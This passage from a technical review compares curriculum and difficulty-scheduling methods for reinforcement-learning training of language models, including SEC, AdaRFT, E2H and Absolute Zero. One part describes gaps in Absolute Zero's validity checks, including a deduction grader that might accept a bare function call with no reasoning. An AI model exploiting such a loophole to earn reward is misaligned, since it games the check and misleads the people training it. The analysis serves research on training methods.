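| 7B, evenly spread | 44.7 | 44.6 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| 7B, mostly easy | 45.1 | 45.0 | 43.5 | 45.9 |

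AdaRFT scored highest in all six settings. Each result comes from a single seed, but the consistency is encouraging. The comparison with the fixed schedule is the most useful because the two methods differ mainly in how the target difficulty changes. The fixed schedule always ends on the hardest problems, even if the model can't solve any of them.

The paper's claim of up to twice the training speed leaves out the computation needed to score the problems' difficulty. A 7-billion-parameter model attempted each of the 10,000 problems 128 times, or 1.28 million rollouts per training set. If PPO samples one answer per problem, as the published algorithm suggests, the 100 training steps need only about 102,000 rollouts, so scoring takes over 12 times as many as training. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this extra computation and note that later runs can reuse the scores. They also tried ratings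 from GPT-4o, which take far less work to produce. AdaRFT still beat plain PPO with these ratings, but by less than with measured pass rates.

### Rewarding measured progress

SEC's bandit rewards a level for producing large updates. *Ladders of Thought* (Liu, Magelinski and colleagues, 2026) rewards improvement directly. Its bandit uses the same moving-average update as SEC, but a level's reward is its current validation accuracy minus a moving average of its past accuracy. If accuracy on medium problems has averaged 40% and is now 46%, the medium level's reward is 0.06. The reward is about 0 for levels the model has mastered and for levels where it makes no progress.

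A reward based on the change in accuracy is closer to what a trainer wants, but it is harder to measure. On a validation set of 200 questions, noise can easily hide a real gain of two points. Also, when the model forgets how to solve problems at one level, its accuracy there falls and the reward becomes negative, so the bandit samples that level less often just when the model needs to practice it again.

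*Ladders of Thought* uses supervised training on a larger model's worked solutions, not RLVR. It also rewrites each question into easier versions by replacing some of its premises with intermediate conclusions, then groups the questions by the number of reasoning steps left. Of the four schedules compared, the bandit had the highest average test accuracy, followed by easy-to-hard stages, random sampling and hard-to-easy stages. The bandit's lead over random sampling was much smaller on validation questions from GSM8K, the training dataset. The scheduler added 3–8% to the running time. The paper's largest gains, such as 32 points on a set of addition and subtraction problems, reflect the rewritten questions as well as the bandit, so they are weak evidence for adaptive scheduling alone.

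### Is a 50% pass rate the right target?

Parashar and colleagues argue that SEC moves on too soon. They write that "being only halfway proficient at solving a problem is often not enough", and give the example of calculus, which takes a strong command of school mathematics to learn.

This objection doesn't quite fit how SEC works. A level that the model solves 90% of the time still scores about 0.6 out of a maximum of 1, so SEC keeps sampling it well after the model passes 50%. When Parashar and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model with SEC, it learned to solve every one-step and two-step Blocksworld plan and 70% of the four-step plans. E2H doesn't require mastery before moving to harder problems either.

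Their direct comparison gives mixed results. The table shows scores on the hard group of each dataset, with both scores where the paper publishes two for the same setting.

| Model and dataset | Random mix | SEC | Best Gaussian schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Blocksworld | 21.1 or 26.3 | 13.8 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 3B, Blocksworld | 38.3 or 38.8 | 42.5 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3B, Blocksworld | 38.9 | 35.8 | 44.1 |
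| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 18.1 | 17.8 | 28.1 or 41.0 |
| Qwen 3B, Countdown | 23.6 or 41.7 | 56.8 | 43.5 or 60.7 |
| Llama 3B, Countdown | 47.9 | 27.5 | 46.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 46.3 | 48.6 | 48.7 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 57.4 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3B, MATH | 22.0 | 33.1 | 32.3 |

The Gaussian schedule clearly did better on Blocksworld. On MATH, the two methods were nearly tied, and both did far better than the random mix for Llama. SEC did worse than the random mix in several cases, most clearly with Llama on Countdown.

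The comparison gives E2H two advantages. The Gaussian column reports the best of three settings, while SEC ran once, with settings from the SEC paper's own experiments. Those experiments used 256 problems per batch, so each of three levels was scored on about 85 problems. The E2H experiments used 8 samples per step and four levels, which leaves at most about two problems per level. A moving average with α = 0.5 gives too little weight to past steps to smooth out that much noise. Still, Parashar and colleagues have a point that SEC needs careful tuning for each model and dataset.

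AdaRFT provides a cleaner test of the target. Shi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the target β set to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and 0.5 gave the highest accuracy throughout training. The result for 0.8 is evidence against requiring near-mastery before moving on. But they didn't test 0.6 or 0.7, so a target somewhat above 50% could still be better. They also say that the theory behind the 50% target, a bound from Bae and colleagues, is an intuition, not a proof that learning is fastest there.

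### How adaptive curricula fail

SEC can give a level a high score because rewards vary for reasons unrelated to reasoning. On the puzzles, a wrong answer in the correct format earned a reward of 0.1. Suppose the model gets a puzzle wrong in all eight attempts but formats four of them correctly. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if four of the answers had been right. A level that the model can't solve could therefore get the highest possible score while the model is still learning the format. Grading errors can have the same effect.

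SEC chooses a level and then samples uniformly within it, so it can't target individual problems. If a tenth of a level's problems are ideal for the model and the model has mastered the rest, the level scores only about 0.1, and SEC rarely samples the useful problems. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on predefined categories and that they haven't tested it on less clearly defined ones.

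AdaRFT has a different problem with mixed batches. If the model always solves half of a batch and never solves the other half, the average reward is 0.5. The target difficulty then doesn't change, even though neither half provides much useful signal.

**The target difficulty can get stuck.** AdaRFT starts with the easiest problems and raises the target only if the model solves more than half of them. The solve rate may never get that high if the model is weak or the verifier rejects many correct answers. AdaRFT always picks the problems nearest to the target, so if the target doesn't move, the model trains on practically the same 1,024 problems at every step. It might eventually memorize enough of them to push the target up without learning much that transfers. Shi and colleagues suggest sampling from a bell curve around the target instead, but leave this for future work. SEC is less likely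 to get stuck because its softmax always gives every difficulty level some chance of selection.

### A proof that adaptive selection can save work

Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* that choosing problems based on the model's own mistakes, which they call an autocurriculum, can greatly reduce the resources needed for training. Their method adapts boosting, a classical technique that combines many weak models into a strong one.

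The method trains models over many rounds, then has them answer each problem by majority vote. It first trains one model to about 75% accuracy. A verifier checks that model's answers to new problems, and the next model trains on a selection weighted toward problems where its own vote could still change the result. With three models, for example, the last one trains only on problems that exactly one of the first two got right, because if both were right or both were wrong, the third vote can't change whether the majority is correct. The method concentrates on undecided problems without a 50% target or difficulty labels.

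The main theorems assume that:

- some model in the class being trained answers every problem correctly;
- the verifier never makes a mistake;
- each problem has exactly one correct answer;
- the models are deterministic, so they always give the same answer to the same problem.

Let d measure the complexity of the model class, and let ε be the allowed final error rate. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, ordinary supervised training needs d/ε worked solutions, while the autocurriculum needs only d. With d = 100 and a target accuracy of 99%, that is 100 solutions instead of 10,000. The autocurriculum still needs about d/ε problems, but for most of them it only has to check the model's answer.

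For reinforcement learning, the cost is the number of rollouts. The theorem assumes a starting model that produces the right chain of reasoning for every problem with a probability of at least 1/C. A small C means a good starting model. Without a curriculum, the bound on the number of rollouts is dC/ε, because the trainer has to search for a correct solution to every problem. With the autocurriculum, it is

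dC + d/ε.

The intensive search now covers only about d problems, and the rest of the work is checking which problems the models already solve. The first bound is larger than the second by a factor of 1/(ε + 1/C). At 99% accuracy, this saving is a factor of 91 if C = 1,000, but only about 2 if C = 2. An autocurriculum therefore helps most when correct solutions are rare and the target accuracy is high.

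The hidden constants could offset much of this saving. The number of rounds is a large constant times 16 · log(1/ε), and each round trains a separate model. Even if the constant were only 1, 99% accuracy would require more than 70 models, and every answer would require a vote among all of them. SEC and AdaRFT each train a single model.

Rajaraman and colleagues extend the supervised result to models that sample their answers at random, as real language models usually do, but with a weaker guarantee of at least 60% accuracy on nearly every problem. The reinforcement-learning theorem covers only deterministic models. It also assumes a fixed starting model and training in separate rounds, while PPO and GRPO update one model continuously. It doesn't cover noisy verifiers or help with problems that the starting model has practically no chance of solving.

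## When does ordering beat a random mix?

Changing the order of tasks often makes almost no difference to the final model. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* provides the strongest evidence: easy-to-hard training and random sampling produced nearly identical scores across six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters. Other teams, however, have measured gains from ordering. One possible explanation is that order matters when the model can't earn a reward on the hard tasks at first and the mix has gaps between difficulty levels, but matters little when the model can earn rewards at every level from the start. The starting pass rates support part of this explanation, but there are clear exceptions.

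### A controlled test with no winner

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* uses three kinds of generated problems. In the "chain" problems, each person's amount depends on the previous person's, so the model has to calculate them in order. In the "sum" problems, the model adds up the amounts several people own. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model has to work out which. The models trained on chains of 1 to 5 steps, sums of 2 to 10 amounts and puzzles with 3 to 6 characters. The tests went up to 18 steps, 19 amounts and 10 characters.

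The team compared uniform sampling with four orderings: one level at a time from easy to hard, the same in reverse, a pool that starts with the easiest level and adds harder ones, and a pool that starts with the hardest level and adds easier ones. All five used the same number of updates. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved after GRPO training. The test problems were much harder than any in training.

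| Model and test | Before training | Random | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, chains of 11 or more steps | 3 | 27 | 28 |
| Llama 3B, chains of 11 or more steps | 44 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen 0.6B, chains of 11 or more steps | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Qwen 1.7B, chains of 11 or more steps | 69 | 75 | 76 |
| Llama 1B, sums of 16 or more amounts | 0 | 53 | 52 |
| Llama 3B, sums of 16 or more amounts | 10 | 87 | 85 |
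| Qwen 0.6B, sums of 16 or more amounts | 51 | 59 | 58 |

Training added as much as 77 points, while the choice of order changed the result by at most 2. With 128 test problems per level, differences that small are within the noise. The other three orders gave similar results, and so did PPO and supervised training.

The easy-to-hard runs repeated their last stage, so on the chains a third of their samples came from the hardest training level, compared with a fifth under random sampling. Despite this advantage, they scored no higher on hard problems. They also forgot very little. After finishing on five-step chains, the 1-billion-parameter Llama still solved 98% of the one-step ones. A five-step chain contains the same calculation as a one-step chain, so the later stages probably continued to train that skill.

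This result has limits, most of which the team acknowledges. The problems are synthetic, the schedules don't react to the model's progress, and larger models or other learning rates might behave differently. The team compared final accuracy, not speed, so a curriculum that reached the same score in half the time would look like a tie. The knights-and-knaves results are weaker evidence than the others. The published settings work out to only about 40 batches of 256 problems, and training improved the models less on these puzzles, which left little room for any order to stand out.

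In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, ordering hurt performance. Every schedule used the same 220,000 tasks' worth of training on a small model with 107 million parameters, and scores fell as the number of easy-to-hard blocks rose. Each schedule was run only once, so the ranking could partly reflect luck. The paper's explanation is that at each switch the model forgets some of the previous block and uses part of the next one to adapt. The paper also suggests that schedules such as E2H did well because their comparisons didn't fix the total budget, but E2H did fix it, at 12,800 samples per schedule.

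### How a random mix creates its own curriculum

In a random mix, progress on easy tasks can bring harder ones within reach without any schedule. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* calls this an implicit curriculum and attributes it to how update size changes with task length.

In its simplified setting, the model must apply L operations in the right sequence. It already knows how to carry out each operation and only has to learn which one comes next. Let Δ be the probability that it takes the correct next step minus the probability that it takes some unrelated one. Apart from lucky guesses, the expected reward is close to Δᴸ, because all L steps have to be right. The size of the update is proportional to

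Δᴸ(1 − Δ).

The first factor is tiny when the model rarely completes the whole sequence, and the second approaches zero once the model has mastered the task. The table gives the expression's value for three lengths.

| Δ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.066 | 0.0070 | 0.00001 |
| 0.95 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.0050 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

At Δ = 0.80, almost all the signal comes from the five-step tasks. By Δ = 0.95, the 15-step tasks provide more than half as much signal as the five-step ones, and the 45-step tasks have begun to contribute. Each length becomes the main source of signal before the next shorter one stops providing any.

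This calculation uses the same Δ for every length, but in the full analysis Δ is lower for longer tasks because the model has to divide its attention among more operations. If the next length is much longer, the model almost masters the short tasks before the long ones provide any signal, and training goes through a long plateau with very little signal from either. The paper proves that keeping the ratio between neighboring lengths moderate shortens these plateaus by a factor that grows as a power of the number of possible states.

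A small transformer behaved as predicted. When trained on a mix of 5-, 15- and 45-step tasks, it improved on each length in turn. When trained on a mix of 5- and 35-step tasks, its reward on the 35-step tasks stayed near zero throughout training.

The team also trained ordinary language models to multiply two numbers of equal length. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that practiced only three-digit or only four-digit multiplication passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps. With only five-digit problems, it scored zero for all 1,000 steps. But when the mix contained every length from three to nine digits, the model learned the lengths one after another and eventually solved some nine-digit problems. With only three-, six- and nine-digit problems, progress stalled for a long time, and accuracy on nine-digit problems stayed at zero.

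A shortage of hard samples can't explain that failure, because nine-digit problems made up a third of the mix with gaps and only a seventh of the complete one. The same comparison on a 4-billion-parameter model is less convincing. The mix with small gaps went up to 10 digits and the mix with large gaps went up to 18, so the second mix had a harder target regardless of the gaps.

None of the multiplication runs followed an ordered schedule, so they don't show whether ordering would have helped. There is reason to doubt it, since a schedule that moved from three digits to six would still reach problems that earn no reward, as the random mix did. In the theory, training on easy tasks also keeps improving the underlying skill for a while after the model solves nearly all of them, so dropping them early could lengthen the plateau. Adding four- and five-digit problems fills the gap between three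 and six digits, which reordering the existing problems can't do.

### Starting from zero reward

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested the most extreme case, a task their model never solved at the start. The model, also a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, had to find a path through a star-shaped graph with 10 branches of 10 nodes each. Training on these graphs alone did not improve the model, and neither did three methods designed for sparse rewards, including one that scores intermediate steps.

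When half of the training graphs had 5 branches of 5 nodes, the model learned to solve the large graphs too, about 85% of them. A model trained only on the 5-by-5 graphs solved about 65% of the large ones.

Easier graphs did not always help. In one mix, the easy graphs had only two branches, and the model learned to check two branches and then answer. In another, each branch had only two nodes, so the model could look up the answer without searching. The model could not solve the large graphs after training on either mix. Intermediate tasks therefore need to teach something the hard tasks require, which a low difficulty score doesn't guarantee.

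Finally, Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all four kinds of graph in equal shares, including the two that had failed to help on their own. The model learned to solve everything in the mix. A model can start with no reward on its target task and succeed without any schedule, as long as the mix contains suitable intermediate tasks. Prakash and Buvanesh didn't test an ordered schedule, which might have been faster.

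### How far should the difficulty rise?

Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, studied a model that could already earn rewards on most of its training problems. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with three random seeds. Four methods competed:

- **Standard GRPO** went through all 7,473 problems once, without using difficulty.
- **The fixed order** went through the same problems from easiest to hardest, according to 32 attempts at each before training.
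- **The medium band** sampled eight answers to a problem and used it only if three to five were correct.
- **The staged curriculum** used the same check but moved through five bands, from 5–7 correct answers down to 4–6, 3–5, 2–4 and finally 1–3.

In the staged curriculum, the trainer tested the model every 50 updates on 128 separate problems for the current band. When the score stopped improving, training went back to the best checkpoint and continued with the next band.

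| Method | Mean test accuracy | Range over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.41% | – |
| Standard GRPO | 64.44% | 64.14–64.59% |
| Fixed order | 65.22% | 64.97–65.35% |
| Medium band | 64.49% | 64.22–64.67% |
| Staged, best checkpoint in the 2–4 band | 65.91% | 65.35–66.79% |
| Staged, after 100 more updates in the 1–3 band | 64.05% | 63.53–64.58% |

The comparison between standard GRPO and the fixed order best isolates the effect of ordering, because both used the same problems once. The fixed order scored higher with every seed, but by only about 0.8 points, or 10 to 11 of the 1,319 test questions. Both scores are inflated because they come from the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

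The staged curriculum did better still, and its advantage over the medium band suggests that a model can benefit from moving past a 50% pass rate. Li and colleagues chose its checkpoints without looking at the test set, which, if anything, put it at a disadvantage in the comparison. However, it was the only method that returned to its best checkpoint several times during training, which could account for some of the gain. With two of the seeds, it beat the fixed order by only 3 and 5 questions.

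Accuracy fell with all three seeds after training moved to the hardest band. Li and colleagues conclude that the difficulty had risen too far. The problem may be that a single correct answer out of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, even if the model reached it by faulty reasoning. Each update apparently came from just one problem, so other problems could not average out such mistakes. This is a more likely cause than a weak signal, because every group in this band contains both correct and wrong answers.

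The drop in accuracy may have come from the model becoming unstable after so much training, rather than from the harder band. With two of the three seeds, 100 more updates in the 2–4 band also lowered accuracy on that band's own test problems, by 9 and 12 points. Test scores from those extra updates would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Do outdated difficulty estimates spoil the order?

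Li and colleagues also tracked 1,495 of the training problems during a standard GRPO run. The average pass rate rose from 66% to 80%. The ranking of the problems changed much less, with a correlation of 0.81 between the first and last rankings. But only 56 of the 270 problems that began in the medium band were still there at the end. Old difficulty estimates therefore harm a filter with fixed thresholds much more than a schedule that uses only the ranking.

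The fixed order shows the same pattern. At step 5,500, the original estimates put the average pass rate for the next 500 problems at 40%, but the model solved them 56% of the time. At step 6,500, the estimated and actual rates were 14% and 15%. Working through thousands of easier problems had barely improved the model on the hardest ones. The fixed order still beat standard GRPO, so the outdated estimates didn't cancel its benefit.

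Li and colleagues report that individual problems often became easier and then harder, or the reverse. They count a reversal when the pass rate moves by at least 0.125 in each direction, and 53% of the problems had at least one. Much of this could be sampling noise. If a problem's true pass rate is 0.5, the difference between two estimates from 32 answers each has a standard error of 0.125. With a threshold of 0.25, only 5% of the problems had a reversal.

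### Does the starting pass rate explain the disagreement?

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, provide the most direct challenge to the idea that ordering beats a random mix only when hard tasks earn no reward and the mix has gaps. They joined GSM8K problems into chains, with the answer to one problem supplying a number for the next. Before training, their 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 83% of single problems, 35% of chains of two, 20% of three, 6.7% of four and 3.6% of five. The mix included every length, and the model could already solve some problems of each, so order should have mattered little.

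Training on one length at a time, from short to long, raised accuracy to 59% on chains of two, 19% on chains of four and 9.8% on chains of five. According to Motwani and colleagues, training on a random mix of all five lengths with the same amount of computation did not improve accuracy on the longer chains. Training only on chains of five didn't help either.

| Experiment | Starting accuracy on the hardest training tasks | Gaps between levels | Ordering compared with a random mix |
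|---|---|---|---|
| Chains, Llama 1B (*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*) | 39% | No | No difference |
| Sums, Llama 1B (*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*) | 4% | No | No difference |
| GSM8K, Qwen 1.5B (Li and colleagues) | About 14% | No | 0.8 points better |
| Joined GSM8K problems, Qwen 3B (Motwani and colleagues) | 3.6% | No | Much better |
| Blocksworld, Qwen 1.5B (E2H) | 0% | Yes | Worse for four of five schedules |
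| Countdown, Qwen 1.5B (E2H) | 0.1% | No | Better or worse, depending on the schedule |

The first three rows fit the explanation. The sums are especially good evidence, because both methods reached 94% on the hardest training level from a starting accuracy of 4%. But Motwani and colleagues started from nearly the same accuracy and got the opposite result. Blocksworld is an exception in the other direction, because the random mix beat most of the schedules even though the hard tasks earned no reward and the mix skipped some plan lengths.

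Wasted rollouts don't fully explain why the random mix failed for Motwani and colleagues. Chains of four and five made up two-fifths of the mix. If all chains of the same length were equally hard, groups of eight rollouts with no correct answer at those lengths would make up only about a quarter of all groups. The rest of the mix should still have taught the model something about chains of two, where it started at 35%. The lack of progress suggests that this run had another problem, such as poorly chosen settings. Their description of the mix's results may also be too negative, since they say that training on single problems brought no improvement on longer chains either, even though it raised accuracy on chains of two from 35% to 39%.

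Most of the gain in their staged results came from training on shorter chains, as in the graph experiment. Accuracy on chains of five rose from 3.6% to 9.2% before the model trained on any chains of that length, and the final stage added only 0.6 points. A random mix without the longest chains might therefore have produced much of the same gain, but that wasn't one of the baselines.

The rule about starting rewards also can't be the whole explanation, because order sometimes matters when there are no rewards. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (Ding and Ye, 2026) used supervised fine-tuning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to compare an easy-to-hard order, a random mix, and a schedule that replaces half of each stage with random samples.

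| Task | Easy to hard | Half and half | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Arithmetic word problems (iGSM) | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Programming (KodCode) | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

Ding and Ye explain the different winners by how much training on one level helps another. If gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients for levels i and j, the transfer from j to i is

(gᵢ · gⱼ)/(gᵢ · gᵢ).

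A value of 1 means that a small update on level j reduces the loss on level i as much as an update on level i would. A value of 0.5 means it reduces the loss half as much, and a negative value means it increases the loss. In Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles strongly improved performance on easier ones, so the model could finish training on hard puzzles without getting worse at easier ones. Transfer was much weaker in the other two tasks, where the model needed to keep training on easier problems.

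This explains forgetting better than gains. The arithmetic chains in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* presumably had strong transfer too, since the model kept its accuracy on the easiest ones, but ordering didn't help. In E2H's Countdown experiments, staged training produced the best score on hard puzzles even though the model did poorly on the easiest ones.

Ding and Ye also used the measured transfer to decide how much practice each level should get. This adaptive version beat all three fixed schedules, scoring 23.1% on Sudoku, 42.8% on word problems and 61.9% on programming. It changes the proportions of the levels as well as their order, so the improvement may not come from order alone.

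A direct test of the explanation would train on the same tasks with and without the intermediate levels, both in order and at random. The multiplication experiment already includes the two random runs. Adding ordered runs on three to nine digits, and on only three, six and nine digits, would show whether a schedule can succeed without the intermediate levels when a random mix fails.

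## How does a model write and check its own tasks?

The curricula described so far choose among tasks supplied by people or by generators that people wrote. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) introduced the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), which starts with almost no tasks. A language model writes short Python programs, a Python executor runs them to find the correct answers, and the same model learns by answering questions about the programs.

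### One function through the loop

Suppose the model, in its role as proposer, writes this function (invented here as an illustration) and the input [3, 5, 9]:

```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        total = n - total
    return total
```

The training step then has six parts:

1. The proposer reads six earlier tasks as examples and writes the new program and its input.
2. The executor runs the program. The total goes from 0 to 3, then 2, then 7, so the correct output is 7.
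3. The trainer stores the program, input and output together in a buffer.
4. The model, now in its role as solver, reads the program and the input and predicts the output.
5. The executor compares the prediction with 7.
6. The trainer updates the model, using one reward for the proposal and another for the answer.

The proposer doesn't need to know the answer to its own question, because a computer can find it almost instantly by running the program. The model has to trace the program step by step in text when it answers. It can therefore set questions that it often gets wrong and still have its answers marked reliably. In the Alice and Bob game of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, Alice had to carry out each task to show that it was possible, whereas in AZR, running the program guarantees that an answer exists.

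### Three kinds of question

Predicting the output from the program and the input is called deduction. AZR also asks two other kinds of question about the same material.

In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output and has to find an input. The executor runs the program on the solver's answer and accepts any input that produces 7. The proposer's input was [3, 5, 9], but [7] also works, which makes this question much easier than the deduction one. Abduction is harder when the program is hard to run backwards, and the solver then usually works by trial and error.

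In induction, the solver has to write the program. The trainer takes a stored program and asks the proposer for a set of inputs (ten in the published example) and a short message describing the function. The executor computes the outputs. The solver sees the message and half of the input-output pairs, such as [4] → 4 and [2, 6] → 4. Its program must produce the right output for every pair, but it can look quite different from the original. The other half of the pairs is hidden to catch programs that merely list the visible answers.

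### The seed program and the buffers

AZR's only seed program is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Before training, the model uses it to write 256 valid tasks, which fill both the deduction and abduction buffers. The induction buffer also starts with 256 tasks. Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without any seed program.

The prompt for each new proposal includes six examples chosen at random from the deduction and abduction buffers, with an instruction to write something different from them. These buffers also supply the programs for induction. If too few proposals in a batch are valid, the trainer fills the gap with stored tasks of the same type.

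Every valid task enters a buffer, even if it earned the proposer no reward. The solver also trains on all valid tasks from the current step. Unlike *DAPO*, AZR therefore doesn't filter tasks by difficulty. Its difficulty reward only influences what the proposer writes later.

### How the proposer earns its reward

The solver attempts each new task eight times to estimate its difficulty. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the share of correct attempts, or 0 if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. If two of the eight attempts at the example give the correct answer, 7, the reward is 0.75. The last column of the table shows an alternative reward that other researchers later tried in AZR.

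| Correct attempts out of 8 | AZR's reward | Reward with a 50% target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

This reward is highest when only one attempt succeeds, so it favors the hardest tasks the solver can still solve. Zhao and colleagues, however, describe it as a reward for moderate difficulty.

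Chance makes the preference less extreme. A task with a true pass rate of p will sometimes fail all eight attempts and earn nothing, so its average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

The proposer's average reward is highest, at 0.65, for tasks that the solver gets right about 26% of the time. It is only 0.53 for a task with a true pass rate of one in eight. More attempts per task would shift the peak toward harder tasks, to a pass rate of about 6% with 64 attempts.

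*CompassPlay* (2026), which reruns AZR with other proposer rewards, describes a fixed penalty for tasks that the solver always or never solves. This description may therefore be based on a version of the code that differs from the published formula.

Measuring difficulty this way takes a lot of sampling. Each step calls for 192 proposals, 64 of each type, so the estimates can require 1,536 attempts. The solver then trains on only one attempt per task, or 192 in total. *CompassPlay* reports that computing the proposer's reward took 44% of the time in each AZR training step.

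### Why there are six baselines

The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the correct format and −1 for a formatting error. The proposer also gets −1 if its program fails the validity checks. Typical rewards differ by role and task type, so a single average would be a poor baseline. For example, if proposals average 0.45, a proposal that gets 0.3 is worse than usual, but it could still be above an average that includes many wrong answers at −0.5.

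AZR therefore calculates a separate mean and standard deviation for each of the six combinations of role and task type, a method Zhao and colleagues call Task-Relative REINFORCE++. If 40 of 64 deduction attempts are correct and the other 24 are wrong but well formatted, the mean reward is 0.44 and the standard deviation is 0.73. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29.

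This changes how very easy and very hard tasks affect training. Under GRPO, a task the model always solves adds nothing to the update. AZR compares attempts at different tasks, so every correct answer to an easy question still gets +0.77. If the solver always gets that question right, these updates cancel out on average, but each one adds noise.

### What the validity checks let through

Before storing a program, AZR checks that it runs without errors and returns something, uses no forbidden modules, and is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. To test determinism, the executor runs the program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ.

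Running each program twice catches only some of the random ones. A program that returns 0 or 1 at random gives matching outputs half the time, and one that returns 0 in 99% of runs passes 98% of the time. If the first program passes, the stored "correct" output is whichever bit it happened to return, and a solver that guesses at random will match it about half the time. The proposer then earns a reward of about 0.5 for a question that teaches nothing.

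Banning Python's `random` module removes the most obvious cases, but the ban doesn't cover `secrets`, which also produces random numbers. The published code does both runs in one process. Python normally picks a new random seed for hashing text each time a process starts, so a program that depends on `hash("cat")` can pass the test every time and still give a different output in a later process.

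The other checks have gaps too:

- The paper names `shutil`, a module that can delete whole folders, as an example of a restricted package, but the published list leaves it out. Zhao and colleagues recommend running the code through an isolated outside service for better safety.
- Nothing checks the message in an induction task. The prompt tells the proposer not to include the program, but a message could still give away the answer or be misleading.
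- The published test for deduction answers defines the program and then evaluates the solver's answer as Python code. As printed, it would seem to accept the answer `f([3, 5, 9])`, which requires no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues don't report a model doing this, and the full system may prevent it.

These checks are imperfect but may be essential. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict program outputs in a similar loop. With a check that required two successful runs with matching outputs, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% under each of three reward combinations. Without the check, accuracy fell below 1% in all four training runs, including two in which the solver's reward still came from the executor.

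Pu and colleagues attribute the failure of those two runs to programs whose output depended on hashing, on how Python displays decimal numbers, or on side effects. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose interpreter can't produce ambiguous outputs. There, the runs with executor rewards stayed near their starting accuracy even without the check, which supports their explanation. But in the coding experiment, removing the check also let in programs that crashed, so that experiment doesn't show how much the test for determinism contributed by itself.

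A code executor can provide dependable answers only for questions about programs that behave the same way every time, and it can't determine whether a question is worth practicing.

### How good were the trained models?

Zhao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and its coding variant. They tested both on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which used AZR's question types. The overall score gives programming and mathematics equal weight.

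| Model | Starting model | Human-curated tasks | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | General | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | General | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | General | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| AZR | General | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Untrained | Coding | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| AceCoder, better version | Coding | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
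| AZR | Coding | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

In a May 2025 comparison of 7-billion-parameter models, training on 57,000 human-curated examples produced a better result than training on AZR's own tasks when both started from the same general-purpose model. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used the human-curated examples, scored 48.6 overall, and AZR scored 46.8. AZR also achieved the highest overall score in the comparison, 50.4, but from a different starting model.

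When both started from the coding model, AZR did much better than AceCoder, mostly because its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points. The paper contrasts this with an average rise of 0.65 points for six models trained on curated programming tasks. The comparison is a little unfair, since four of the six started from a version that already scored 37.0 in mathematics and had less room to improve. The two that started from the coding model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than AZR.

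Some of the 1.8-point lead over Open-Reasoner-Zero could be luck. Each model gave one answer per question, and a single question on either of the 30-question AIME tests changes the overall score by 0.28 points, so the lead equals six or seven AIME questions. The paper doesn't show how much scores vary between repeated runs.

### Do larger models gain more?

The coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that AZR helps larger models more.

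| Starting model | Programming gain | Mathematics gain | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3B | 3.7 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7B | 5.0 | 15.2 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14B | 3.6 | 22.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 3.2 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 2.8 | 13.3 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

The trend comes entirely from mathematics. In programming, the largest coding model gained no more than the smallest. It also started with a lower mathematics score than the 7-billion-parameter version (20.2 against 23.9) and solved none of the 60 AIME problems. Some of its gain may therefore reflect abilities it already had but didn't show in the first test. The general-purpose models' overall gains differed much less, at 7.0 points for 7 billion parameters and 8.0 for 14 billion.

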